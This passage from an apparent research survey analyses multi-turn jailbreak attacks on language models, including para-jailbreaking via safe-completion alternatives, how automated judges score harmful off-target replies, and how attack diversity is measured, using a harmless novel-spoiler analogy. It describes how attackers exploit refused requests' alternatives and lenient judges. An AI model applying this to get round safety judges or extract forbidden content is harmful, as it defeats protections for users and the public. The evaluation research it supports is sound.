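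Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5 can't show that safe completion causes para-jailbreaking, because the two models differ in much more than their safety training. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that OpenAI's method introduces new weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from a different developer, also had a substantial para rate, so the problem is not confined to OpenAI's version of the method. A cleaner test would run the attack on two models that differ only in whether they learned refusals or safe completions. Yuan and colleagues trained such a pair but tested it on single prompts from users.

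GPT-5's total was also much lower than GPT-4o's, and its direct rate was lower still. If a harmful alternative usually reveals less than a full answer, going from 96% direct success to 12% direct and 51% para is an improvement, though defenders still need to look for these harmful alternatives.

### What the theorems prove

Wang and colleagues also offer three theorems. In the first, they conclude that deception makes para success at least as likely as under a baseline attack. They consider turns where the victim gives a safe direct answer and also offers an alternative, and where no earlier direct answer was harmful. Let *q* be the chance that the alternative is harmful, given the conversation so far and the safe direct answer. They assume that at some turn, for every threshold ε between 0 and 1, the deceptive attack is at least as likely as the baseline to produce these conditions with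 *q* ≥ ε.

Suppose half the baseline conversations reach a refusal whose alternative is harmful with probability 0.2, and the rest never reach one. Para success is then 10%. If half the deceptive conversations reach a refusal whose alternative is harmful with probability 0.6, para success is 30%. These numbers satisfy the assumption because, for every threshold, the share of conversations with a probability of harm above it is at least as high under the deceptive attack. The proof adds up the differences over all thresholds to show that the deceptive attack has the higher average.

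The assumption that an attack reaches riskier states is therefore close to the conclusion that it has a higher risk of success. Experiments are needed to test whether deception does reach riskier states, because the theorem assumes it. The proof also counts only one reply in each conversation, the one at the turn where the assumption holds, although the definition of para success covers a harmful alternative at any turn.

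The second theorem concerns an attacker with its own evaluator, whose verdicts carry some information about the final judge's decision. The attacker picks the question most likely to draw a reply that refuses the request but offers an alternative that the evaluator flags. The theorem shows that this raises a lower bound on the success rate, which does not necessarily raise the rate itself. For example, an attack with a guaranteed minimum of 20% could have an actual rate of 25%, while another with a minimum of 10% has an actual rate of 50%. The third theorem adds the assumption that deception does not reduce the average chance of direct success, and concludes that total success increases.

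All three theorems assume that every reply passes the victim's internal safety check. This simplifies how safe completion works. In Yuan and colleagues' method, graders score answers during training, and the deployed model has only the behavior it learned from those scores, not a separate filter.

### Whether the alternatives add anything

The judge in these experiments assesses whether content is harmful with respect to the request, but not whether the attacker could have found the same content with a search engine. In the paper's opening illustration, GPT-5 declines to give procedures or help with acquisition, then lists laboratory equipment and explains what each item is for. Wang and colleagues present this as a successful para-jailbreak in a highly guarded field, but the items shown are standard in biology laboratories, and a sceptic could say that the attacker could have found the same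 information in a textbook.

A list of public facts can still help an attacker if a model has selected them for a particular purpose, because the selection shows which facts matter. This may save more time than any single fact. The attacker can also ask about each item in turn. In the novel example, the cast list may be on the publisher's website, but an assistant that picks out the three characters who matter in the last chapter has still revealed something about the plot.

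The published rates can't show whether the alternatives in para successes give people any real help. Specialists could compare each alternative with what a non-specialist could find in an hour's searching, or researchers could give people the alternatives and test whether they got any further with a harmless equivalent of the task. The same doubt applies to direct successes, since a victim model may also answer a forbidden question with common knowledge. The doubt is more serious for para successes because OpenAI's policy deliberately allows general information, so the judge could count an alternative as harmful when the policy treats it as a correct safe completion.

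### The evidence for safe completion

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. They compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair had the same design and the same amount of safety training, and differed only in the type of safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways.

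In the controlled comparison, safe completion improved safety on dual-use prompts, where the user's purpose is unclear, and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. The safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal activity, though the researchers think these extra failures were mostly minor. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, mainly because the model gave explanations and alternatives instead of bare refusals. From o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, safety improved by nine percentage points on dual-use prompts and ten on malicious ones.

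GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were also less severe than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, a grading model rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The grader did not have OpenAI's content policy, so its ratings did not simply measure how well a model had learned the company's rules.

Human reviewers broadly agreed. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, also without seeing the policy. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They judged the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model more helpful in 30%. The safe-completion model's share of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower.

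This is OpenAI's assessment of its own method, but the controlled pair and the independent reviewers make it fairly strong evidence about ordinary use. The graders assessed whole answers, so a harmful alternative would have counted against the model if they had spotted it. The evidence is much weaker for persistent attackers, because the prompts were fixed in advance, whereas an attacker in a multi-turn jailbreak can study each alternative and ask about it next. Safe completion may well make failures rarer and milder for most users while giving such an attacker more to build on than a bare refusal would. But the o3 example shows that a model trained to refuse may give the full answer when the question sounds innocent.

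### Related and unrelated harm

The evidence on para-jailbreaking covers harm related to the request, like the invented brother, but not unrelated harm, like the author's fee. Wang and colleagues define a harmful part by its relation to the target request, describing the content as belonging to "a sub-part or related part of the query". Their 51% for GPT-5 therefore doesn't measure how often the model revealed something harmful on another subject.

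This definition also overlaps with partial compliance. If the assistant declines to reveal the ending but offers to say who inherits the house, the offer is both an alternative and part of the answer. The formula does not specify the boundary between the two, so a different judge could move some successes from para to direct without changing the total.

There is much less evidence about unrelated harm. Xiong and colleagues mention drift towards irrelevant harmful content, but their relevance score does not count such cases, and a low score could equally mean a harmless digression. Their HarmBench results provide some indirect evidence. Qwen3Guard, a general safety filter used in its strict setting, flagged ActorBreaker's results for 91.5% of requests, whereas the HarmBench classifier, which checks replies against the request, accepted 59.0%. The 32.5-point difference suggests that many replies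 contained something objectionable without doing what the attacker asked. Some of that content may have been related to the request, some unrelated, and some only borderline, but the filter's verdict does not distinguish between them.

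## How judges score harmful but off-target replies

A judge that returns a single verdict has to combine two questions: whether the reply contains anything forbidden, and whether it does what the target request asked. Crossing these questions gives four kinds of reply. For a reader who wants the ending of the novel, they might look like this:

| | Answers the request | Does not answer the request |
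|---|---|---|
| Harmful | "The narrator burns the will and leaves the country." | "The narrator invented her brother." |
| Harmless | "It ends on a wistful note." | "You might enjoy the author's earlier novels." |

The lower-left cell may seem impossible, because a real answer to a forbidden request is itself forbidden. It holds replies that answer in form only, such as one too vague to give anything away. The off-target harmful response is in the upper-right cell. The main types of judge treat the four cells differently:

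| Type of judge | Harmful answer | Harmful, off target | Harmless answer | Harmless, off target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase check | Success | Success | Success | Success |
| General safety classifier | Success | Success | Failure | Failure |
| HarmBench classifier | Success | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Graded model judge | High score | Usually a low score | Low to middling score | Low score |

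The first row assumes that the reply contains no refusal phrase. The check searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and records a success if it finds none, so it counts a recommendation of other novels as a jailbreak. It can also mistake a successful jailbreak for a refusal. The list of phrases in *SEMA* includes "I do not", so if the assistant revealed the ending by quoting the narrator's last line, "I do not regret it", the check would record a refusal. It would normally miss para-jailbreaking too, because the harmful alternative follows a refusal.

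A general safety classifier checks a reply for harmful content, regardless of what the attacker wanted. Qwen3Guard, for example, sorts replies into safe, controversial and unsafe, and the tests in *SEMA* count only the unsafe ones as successes. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, notes that such classifiers can wrongly count a toxic reply that doesn't answer the request as a success, and can miss a harmful answer written in neutral language.

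The HarmBench classifier is a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to judge whether a reply is an instance of the requested behaviour. Its input is the reply and a description of that behaviour. Harmful text about something else isn't an instance, so the invented brother counts as a failure. The rules also exclude harmless replies, vague or very short instances, and replies that merely discuss the behaviour. If the request involves programming, the reply must contain code. Partial answers are harder to classify. Revealing that a cousin inherits the house gives away some of the ending, and the classifier has to judge whether that is enough.

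### A score that multiplies harm by alignment

Graded judges can give partial credit, so their treatment of off-target harm depends on the formula. *SEMA* uses this one to reward an attacker during training:

R = ½ · *a* · (κ + δ)

Here *a* is the reply's alignment with the target request, κ is its compliance risk (how dangerous or illegal the content itself is), and δ is its level of detail. GPT-4.1-mini reads the request and the victim model's last reply and scores each from 0 to 10 in whole numbers. Dividing the scores by ten puts all three between 0 and 1.

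Some invented scores for the novel show how the formula behaves:

| Reply | *a* | κ | δ | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the ending in detail | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Reveals in detail how the narrator invented her brother | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Says that the novel ends on a wistful note | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Describes the style of the last chapter at length, without any plot | 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.315 |

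The first two replies are equally dangerous and detailed, but the second gets less than a quarter of the score because it is off-target. This penalty makes sense for training an attacker, which would otherwise drift towards harmless questions.

A defender can't judge how harmful a reply is from the final score, R, alone. The invented brother and the wistful note both get 0.18, although one is a serious leak and the other gives away nothing. The harmless description of the last chapter scores higher than either, because detail raises the score even when the risk is zero. A tester who also records *a* and κ can pick out the replies with low alignment and high risk.

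That still depends on the grader scoring risk independently of alignment, and the instructions offer little guidance on how to do so. Of their six scored examples, three show replies that fulfil the request, with risk scores between 8 and 10, and three show replies that don't, with risk scores of 1. None shows a dangerous reply to the wrong question. One of the low-risk examples has a risk score of 1 but an explanation that gives the score as 9.

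### One set of attacks under several judges

*SEMA* uses the formula only for training. It measures success with separate judges, which it ranks from most to least lenient: the refusal-phrase check, Qwen3Guard, the HarmBench classifier, and GPT-4o-mini with an adapted set of HarmBench instructions. The adapted instructions explicitly exclude off-target replies, which are harmful but don't satisfy the request.

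The differences are large. These are the success rates on 159 HarmBench requests against GPT-oss-20B, with one attempt at each request:

| Attack | No refusal phrase | HarmBench classifier | GPT-4o-mini judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorBreaker | 91.7% | 14.1% | 3.2% |
| Crescendo | 64.8% | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| SEMA | 57.9% | 39.0% | 15.1% |
| Chain of Attack | 47.2% | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| X-Teaming | 30.2% | 18.9% | 6.9% |
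| Foot-in-the-Door | 17.0% | 6.9% | 3.8% |

(Chain of Attack plans a series of questions that move closer in meaning to the target, then revises them during the conversation.)

The choice of judge changes the ranking as well as the rates. ActorBreaker is first by a wide margin on the phrase check, fourth with the HarmBench classifier, and fifth with GPT-4o-mini. *SEMA* says the phrase check is lenient because many recent models avoid a plain refusal and instead write something harmless on a related subject. If so, most of the gap between the first two columns comes from harmless replies, not off-target harm.

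Other kinds of failure also contribute to the gap. Replies from GPT-oss-20B were limited to 1,000 tokens each, possibly including the model's reasoning. An answer that was cut off early could pass the phrase check but fail a judge that checks for substance. The order of strictness doesn't always hold either, since GPT-4o-mini accepted slightly more replies than the HarmBench classifier for one other attack in the same test.

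Qwen3Guard's place in the ranking is more informative about off-target harm. It accepts more replies than the HarmBench classifier, as it did in Xiong and colleagues' test of ActorBreaker. The obvious explanation is that it accepts harmful replies that are off-target, but the two classifiers may also disagree about what is harmful, so the ranking alone doesn't show how many off-target replies there are.

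### What text the judge reads

A judge can also miss harmful content because the reply containing it is never passed to the judge. SEMA scores only the victim model's last reply, and MUSE scores only the answers to the repeated original request, while some judges read the whole conversation.

Suppose an assistant tells a reader at turn two that a novel's narrator invented her brother, at turn three that a cousin inherits the house, and at turn four that the narrator is abroad on the final page. At turn five, it recommends another novel. It refuses whenever it is asked directly how the first novel ends.

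A judge that sees only the last reply finds nothing wrong, even with good criteria. MUSE also records a failure. A safety classifier that reads every reply would flag the one at turn two, for something the reader didn't ask for. A judge given the whole conversation and the target request might conclude that the reader now has much of the ending, although no single reply contains it.

Repeating the original request makes a success easy to interpret, because the judged answer always responds to *x*. But this method measures something slightly different from what the attacker obtained. The model may refuse the blunt request where a softer one would have worked, which would understate the danger. The repeated request may also bring a drifting conversation back to the target, producing a success that the attacker's own questions would not have reached.

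A judge that reads the whole conversation catches answers given in pieces, but it also has to separate what the victim revealed from what the attacker supplied. If the reader guesses that the narrator burns the will and the assistant calls this an interesting theory, the transcript contains the ending even though the assistant never confirmed it.

### The cross-check with three judges

Zhang and colleagues measured how much success rates depend on the judge. They ran five attacks with their original search budgets on 159 HarmBench requests and scored the results in two ways. The first used each attack's own judge. The second required three judges to agree: two yes-or-no judges adapted from Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door, and a five-point judge adapted from ActorBreaker and X-Teaming.

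| Attack | GPT-4o, own judge | GPT-4o, all three | GPT-5, own judge | GPT-5, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 49.1% | 81.1% | 20.8% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 72.6% | 56.6% | 37.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 12.0% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 19.0% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 43.4% | 35.2% | 25.8% |

On GPT-4o, Foot-in-the-Door's own judge accepted 138 of the 159 requests, but all three judges accepted only 28. For Crescendo, the count fell from 118 to 103. Chain of Attack is the strongest on both models by its own judge, whereas X-Teaming is the strongest on both when all three judges must agree. Zhang and colleagues say the largest drops occur because the two yes-or-no judges are more permissive.

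Foot-in-the-Door lost 110 requests when all three judges had to agree, but those replies were not necessarily all off-target. Judges can also disagree about a partial answer, an answer full of warnings, or a harmless reply on the right subject. One overly strict judge is enough to reject a real success. If each judge independently rejected 10% of real successes, requiring all three to agree would keep only about 73% of them. Each attack's own judge is essentially one of the three, so requiring agreement should always lower the success rate or leave it unchanged.

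The judge may also affect the attack itself. If an attack stops as soon as its own judge scores a reply as a success, a lenient judge ends conversations that could have gone further. With a stricter judge, Foot-in-the-Door might have reached more than 17.6%.

Results for Chain of Attack on GPT-4o vary even more between papers. When Yan and colleagues ran it for comparison with MUSE, it succeeded for only 8.5% of HarmBench requests, compared with 92.5% and 49.1% in Zhang and colleagues' two measurements. A smaller search budget alone seems unlikely to explain the gap, since the rate with three judges was still 44.7% when Zhang and colleagues allowed at most ten exchanges. The selection of requests, the implementation of the attack and the judge's instructions may all have contributed. *SEMA* reports a 19.5% success rate for the same attack on HarmBench, but against a different model, GPT-4.1-mini.

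### Separate scores for separate qualities

One response to this disagreement is to ask the judge several narrow questions instead of one broad one. StrongREJECT, from 2024, was an early step in this direction. Its developers had noticed that some apparent jailbreaks contained nothing useful. Their judge gives refusals a score of zero. It rates other replies on how convincing and how specific they are, then combines the two ratings. It doesn't rate relevance separately, so it's unclear how it should score convincing detail about the wrong subject.

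JADES, a later judge that Mu describes, instead starts by breaking the request into smaller, weighted questions. It finds the sentences in the reply that are relevant to each question, scores each partial answer on five levels, and adds up the weighted scores. For the novel, the questions might be what happens to the will (weight 0.4), who gets the house (0.3) and where the narrator goes (0.3). A reply that reveals only the cousin's inheritance scores 0.3, which is at least a partial success because it is above the 0.25 threshold. The invented brother is irrelevant to all three questions and scores nothing.

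Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, separate the qualities more explicitly. Their judge is Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. It answers four questions about each reply:

- Stance: how the reply handles the request.
- Relevance: how directly it addresses the specific goal.
- Specificity: how concrete and usable the content is.
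- Completeness: how much of the request it fulfils.

The overall score is the probability that the reply complies at least partly, multiplied by the reply's specificity. Relevance and completeness are diagnostic measures and don't affect the score.

These questions are better at showing why a reply failed, but they still have no category for off-target harm. Of the seven stance options, one is for a refusal with a *safe* alternative and another is for a reply that answers a different, *harmless* question, but none is for a harmful answer to a different question. The relevance scale has the same gap. Its lowest level is for replies unrelated to the goal, the next is for harmless treatments of the general topic, and the top two are for replies that address the goal partly or directly. The invented brother example is on topic and harmful but doesn't address the goal, so a judge would have to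 choose a level that doesn't fit.

### Whether the content is true

If the assistant invents a plausible last chapter, a judge without the manuscript will probably count the reply as a full success, even though the reader has learned nothing about the real chapter. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, therefore call a jailbreak successful only if the reply is relevant, factually correct, in a workable order and complete enough to use.

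Their judge, SEAV, assesses these qualities in four stages:

1. It splits the reply into steps, keeping the original wording.
2. It searches the web for evidence on each step and marks the step as verified, "factual only" (true but irrelevant to the request) or unverified.
3. If the steps form a procedure, it works out which ones depend on others and checks that the order respects this. It sees the steps in shuffled order when it infers the dependencies, so the original order can't give them away.
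4. It weighs all this evidence and gives a score from 0 to 1. Anything above 0.25 counts as a success.

To test whether judges catch factual errors, Wu and colleagues used 154 replies in which a model had deliberately given a wrong answer to a harmful request. StrongREJECT accepted 95.5% of them as jailbreaks, JADES 79.2% and an ordinary model judge 57.8%. Giving the ordinary judge web search only lowered this to 57.1%. SEAV accepted the fewest, but still 42.2%. Wu and colleagues didn't check each reply independently, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been right.

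To test whether judges notice steps in the wrong order, Wu and colleagues used 137 harmless how-to guides. They reordered the steps of each guide twice, once so that they still worked and once so that a step came before one it depended on. When the new order didn't work, SEAV reversed 61.0% of its success verdicts and StrongREJECT only 1.5%. The ordinary model judge reversed 71.9%, but it also reversed 26.6% when the new order did work, compared with 9.6% for SEAV, so some of the ordinary judge's apparent sensitivity to order was inconsistency.

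Wu and colleagues then applied SEAV to replies that other datasets had labelled as successful jailbreaks. It rejected 26 of 51 from JailbreakBench, 17 of 49 from WildGuardMix and 15 of 68 from GPTFuzz, but none of the 77 from JailbreakQR. Nobody has established whether SEAV or the earlier label was right in each case. SEAV also costs more than a single verdict. It uses about eight model calls and five searches per reply, or roughly $200 per thousand replies.

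Checking the facts in a reply brings the measured success rate closer to what an attacker could use, but it can count an attack as a failure when the victim model tried to help and got the details wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a model should refuse some requests outright, and that even a false answer to these is a policy failure. They recommend using SEAV alongside judges of refusal and harmfulness.

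SEAV doesn't record off-target harm separately either. Its "factual only" label covers true statements about both the brother and the weather. The same seems to be true of FJAR, another 2026 judge. Wu and colleagues describe it as sorting replies into five classes: rejective, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful. FJAR would presumably class an off-target harmful reply as irrelevant, along with any harmless change of subject.

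### Agreement with human raters

Mu compared six judges on two sets of replies with human labels. Five of the judges need a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same one for all five. The sixth, the HarmBench classifier, used its own model. JailbreakQR has 400 replies, including refusals. JailMeter-Eva has 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, some from Crescendo attacks, and excludes refusals.

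JADES agreed most closely with the human labels, at 92.3% on the first set and 95.2% on the second. StrongREJECT reached 89.5% and 93.0%, and the HarmBench classifier reached 88.3% on the first set. Mu concludes that breaking the assessment into parts helps. This is plausible, although the same team produced both JADES and JailbreakQR and may have built similar assumptions into them.

Accuracy can make a judge look better than it is when most attacks fail. Human labelers marked only 73 of the 330 replies in the second set as successful, so a judge that rejected everything would be right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge was right on 85.5% of the 330 replies, but only 64.7% of the replies it marked as successful were successes according to the human labels.

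A judge's underlying model may matter as much as the questions it answers. Wu and colleagues also tested JADES on JailbreakQR using Gemini 3 Flash, leaving out replies people had labelled as partial successes. That should have made the task easier, but JADES was only 81.3% accurate and missed 35% of the real successes. On the same replies, StrongREJECT reached 92.0% and SEAV 91.6%. SEAV's extra checks therefore gave it no advantage in matching these human labels. That isn't necessarily a fault, because the people who labelled the replies weren't checking facts as SEAV does.

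*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng et al., 2026) compared Jev with human raters using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. On 1,360 replies from StrongREJECT's human-rated set, Jev reached 0.809 and StrongREJECT's scorer 0.811. On HarmBench's validation set, Jev's agreement with individual raters was 0.748, about the same as the raters' agreement with one another, 0.736. Jev did less well on replies from GPT-3.5, with 0.668 against 0.790 for StrongREJECT's scorer. These figures come from one general yes-or-no question and a later version of Jev than Tan and colleagues used, so they don't validate the separate scores for stance, relevance, specificity and completeness.

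*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a much less favourable result. The researchers ran five single-turn attacks on four open models, kept the replies that a StrongREJECT scorer had called harmful, and had people rate 6,642 of them. The raters found only 1,437 harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) The researchers then tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, these judges did little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy fell to 45% for one combination of attack and model.

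The choice of replies explains some of the contrast with Mu's results. Every reply in this study had already convinced one automated judge, so the clear refusals and obvious failures were gone. But an attacker that searches until a judge reports success produces just this kind of sample. Attacks that make many attempts are especially likely to find a judge's mistakes. The researchers suggest a simple correction:

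corrected ASR = reported ASR × precision

Precision is the share of attacks marked successful by the judge that people confirm as successful. If the judge's ASR is 60% and people confirm half of a sample of those successes, the corrected ASR is 30%. In one comparison, the attack with the highest ASR before correction had the lowest ASR afterward.

The study also weakens the case for relying on unanimity. For several of the requested behaviours, the four judges agreed almost completely and were still wrong. When three misjudged a reply, the fourth usually did too, which suggests that they share weaknesses. The study did not include multi-turn attacks, so it doesn't show how often the judges in Zhang and colleagues' cross-check were unanimously wrong, but it does mean that the 28 Foot-in-the-Door successes that all three judges accepted could include some errors.

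Even perfect agreement with these human labels wouldn't show that a judge can recognise off-target harm. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the raters used a scale from 1 to 5 and counted 3 or more as harmful. A reply that seems to engage but redirects the conversation or avoids direct compliance gets a 2, whatever it reveals. JailbreakQR labels replies as failed, partial or successful. On either scale, a rater could put the invented brother in the same class as a polite refusal, and a judge that did the same would be scored as correct.

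## How the diversity of attacks is measured

A set of attack conversations can vary in several ways, and papers often call all of them "diversity". In the example of the novel:

- *Targets* vary when one reader wants the ending and another wants the author's fee.
- *Strategies* vary when two readers both want the ending, but one builds up to it through background questions and the other poses as a translator throughout.
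- *Attack actions* vary when a reader asks for background, then for part of the answer, then changes the stated purpose, instead of asking five background questions.
- *Wording* varies when one reader asks "How does it end?" and another asks "What happens in the last chapter?"

An attacker that chooses its own targets can raise its diversity score just by switching targets. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker to find any prompt that drew a toxic reply, so its variety includes variety of targets. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) instead generated varied goals first, then rewarded the attacker for pursuing each goal in different styles. AdvBench and HarmBench fix the targets, so only the other three kinds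 of variety come from the attacker.

### Overlap in wording

The usual measure of diversity in wording is Self-BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words in one text also occur in the other texts of the set. A higher score means more repetition. Hong and colleagues average it over runs of two to five words, and *DiveR-CT* (2024), a paper on single-message attackers, subtracts the average from 1 so that a higher score means more diversity.

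In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) asked crowdworkers to write sets of replies to the same prompt. Some sets had varied content, and others said much the same thing in different words, such as five ways of telling a latecomer that nothing had happened yet. Measures based on word sequences were poor at distinguishing the two kinds of set. Models of sentence similarity did better, and people did much better than any automatic measure.

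Tevet and Berant also found that changing how randomly a model picks its words mostly affects the form of its output, not the meaning. A tester who reruns an attack with more randomness may therefore get the same plan in different words.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

The embeddings that Xiong and colleagues used to measure relevance can also compare attacks with one another. Each embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers and works like an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows, **u** and **v**, line up:

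cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) ÷ (|**u**| |**v**|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the lists' matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. The similarity is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite arrows.

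The common measure of diversity is one minus the average similarity over all pairs:

diversity = 1 − mean pairwise similarity

Three conversations form three pairs. If their similarities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the mean is 0.8 and the diversity is 0.2.

Measured diversity depends on which texts are compared. Ren and colleagues compare the attack prompts from repeated trials on the same target. *X-Teaming* (2025) measures the diversity of plans and messages separately. For one example request, ten of its plans had an average diversity of 0.82. That figure covers the personas, contexts and approaches written in the plans, and an attacker could still turn ten such plans into rather similar questions.

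An average over pairs can also hide duplicates. Suppose one attacker produces five copies each of two scripts, with a similarity of 1 between copies and 0.2 between the scripts. Its diversity is 0.44. A second attacker produces ten different conversations, each with a similarity of 0.6 to every other, and its diversity is lower, at 0.40. Hong and colleagues warn that a few dissimilar attacks can look diverse while covering few of the attacks that work.

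The Vendi Score, which *DiveR-CT* also reports, handles this case better. It uses the whole table of similarities and can be read as an effective number of distinct texts. The two-script attacker scores about 2.0 and the second attacker about 4.2.

### Diversity at each turn

Xiong and colleagues compare conversations one turn at a time. For each target request, they take the attacker's messages at turn one, calculate the average distance between pairs, and repeat this for each later turn that at least two conversations reached. They average the scores over turns and then over requests. The distance for each pair is

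(1 − cosine similarity) ÷ 2

so similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, and a diversity of 0.1 instead of 0.2. On HarmBench, Xiong and colleagues report 0.201 for TROJail and 0.238 for X-Teaming. Without the halving, the scores would be about 0.40 and 0.48.

This version can reveal an attacker that always opens with the same question and only varies later, which a comparison of whole conversations might miss. But it gives turns equal weight even when they supply different numbers of pairs. If three conversations stop after turns two, three and five, turns one and two each supply three pairs, turn three supplies one, and turns four and five supply none, so they don't count. TROJail's conversations stop when they succeed, so the later turns also over-represent attacks that were slow or failed. The measure compares messages by position, so two conversations with the same questions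 in a different order look diverse.

### The formula in NEXUS

Rafiei Asl, Narula and colleagues (2025), in *NEXUS*, a paper on an attack that searches a network of related topics, measure diversity among successful conversations only. They join the messages of each conversation into one text before embedding it. With *n* conversations, their printed formula is

diversity = 1 − (1/*n*²) × (sum of the similarities, with each pair counted once)

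A set of *n* conversations has only *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so dividing the sum of their similarities by *n*² doesn't give an average. Three identical conversations have no diversity, but their three pairs each have a similarity of 1, so the formula gives 1 − 3/9 = 0.67. For larger sets of identical conversations, the result approaches 0.5, and it can never go lower.

However, Rafiei Asl and colleagues report scores between 0.28 and 0.38 for NEXUS, which are lower than the printed formula can produce. They cite Tevet and Berant, whose definition divides by the number of pairs and puts a minus sign in front. Adding 1 to that definition gives the common measure, under which three identical conversations score 0.

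The most likely explanation is that the paper used the ordinary average and contains a misprint. The calculation may instead have counted every pair twice and included each conversation's similarity to itself. Dividing by *n*² would then be correct and identical conversations would score 0, but the example with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would score 0.13, not 0.2.

Implementing the formula as printed also makes scores depend on the number of successes. If the average similarity is 0.8, three successful conversations score 0.73 and ten score 0.64. An attacker that rarely succeeds would therefore look more diverse even if its conversations were just as similar.

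### Why raw distance mostly measures topic

Even a correct average may measure the wrong thing. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, a paper from October 2026 by several of the people behind MultiBreak, tested what embeddings respond to. They had a language model write attack prompts that combined 50 AdvBench requests with strategies from two published lists, then compared pairs of prompts. With the Qwen3-Embedding-8B model and one of the lists, the average similarities were:

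| What the two prompts share | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| Request and strategy | 0.717 |
| Request only | 0.649 |
| Strategy only | 0.347 |

Raw distance mostly measures topic. Changing the request lowered the similarity by 0.370, while changing the strategy lowered it by 0.068. On the common measure, an attacker would score about 0.28 by repeating one strategy on one request, about 0.35 by changing only the strategy each time, and 0.65 by applying a single strategy to different requests.

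The other combinations of list and embedding model showed the same pattern less strongly. In those, changing the request mattered two to three times as much as changing the strategy. These were single prompts, so each had to contain the request. The early questions in a multi-turn attack may barely mention it, so the topic could matter less there.

The confound is worst when a researcher pools conversations about different requests. With ten requests and ten conversations for each, only 450 of the 4,950 pairs share a request. Comparing conversations only within a request avoids that problem, but the shared topic still raises every similarity score and narrows the measured differences between strategies.

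### Removing the request before measuring

One remedy is to remove the part of each embedding that identifies the request. If each attack message were a point in a room, messages about the novel's ending might be near the east wall and messages about the author's fee near the west wall, with each point's height depending on the strategy. Flattening the room from east to west would remove the difference between the requests and keep the differences in height. A real embedding has many more dimensions, and the request may affect many directions at once.

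Beutel and colleagues find these directions from embeddings of the goals themselves, then subtract the part of each attack's embedding that lies along them. Song and colleagues use LEACE, a method that learns from attacks labelled by request. It removes enough from each embedding that no weighted sum of the remaining numbers can predict which request an attack was about. Both groups then compare the resulting embeddings using cosine similarity.

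Song and colleagues applied Xiong and colleagues' per-turn measure in four ways, comparing attacks within each request or across all requests, with and without the removal. These are some of the AdvBench results:

| Attacker | Within a request, raw | Across requests, raw | Within a request, removed | Across requests, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoFiBreak | 0.274 | 0.372 | 0.344 | 0.363 |
| TROJail | 0.243 | 0.393 | 0.350 | 0.340 |
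| Crescendo | 0.221 | 0.408 | 0.236 | 0.259 |
| X-Teaming | 0.267 | 0.383 | 0.212 | 0.209 |
| SEMA | 0.103 | 0.338 | 0.143 | 0.174 |

Which attacker ranks first depends on the version of the measure. Among the ten attackers tested, TROJail ranks sixth within a request on the raw measure and first after the removal. Crescendo leads across requests on the raw measure. CoFiBreak leads within a request on the raw measure and across requests after the removal. Song and colleagues use the across-request measure after the removal for their main results. That is a reasonable way to detect a script reused across requests, but CoFiBreak's training rewarded a similar kind of distance, calculated with a different embedding model, so its lead there is unsurprising.

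The removal is also imperfect. Song and colleagues note that subtler traces of the request may remain. The method may remove too much as well, because anything that tends to go with a particular request can disappear with it. If attackers nearly always use fiction for one request and professional roles for another, the method can treat that difference as part of the topic and remove it.

The risk looks greatest on AdvBench. With 520 requests, LEACE can remove up to 519 directions, but the small embedding model used for these scores, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, produces only 384 numbers per text. LEACE could therefore remove much of the embedding's information about strategy. HarmBench has 159 requests, so LEACE can remove at most 158 directions, and more than half of the embedding's dimensions remain. On HarmBench, TROJail ranks first in both "removed" columns, narrowly ahead of CoFiBreak.

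### Labelled actions and entropy

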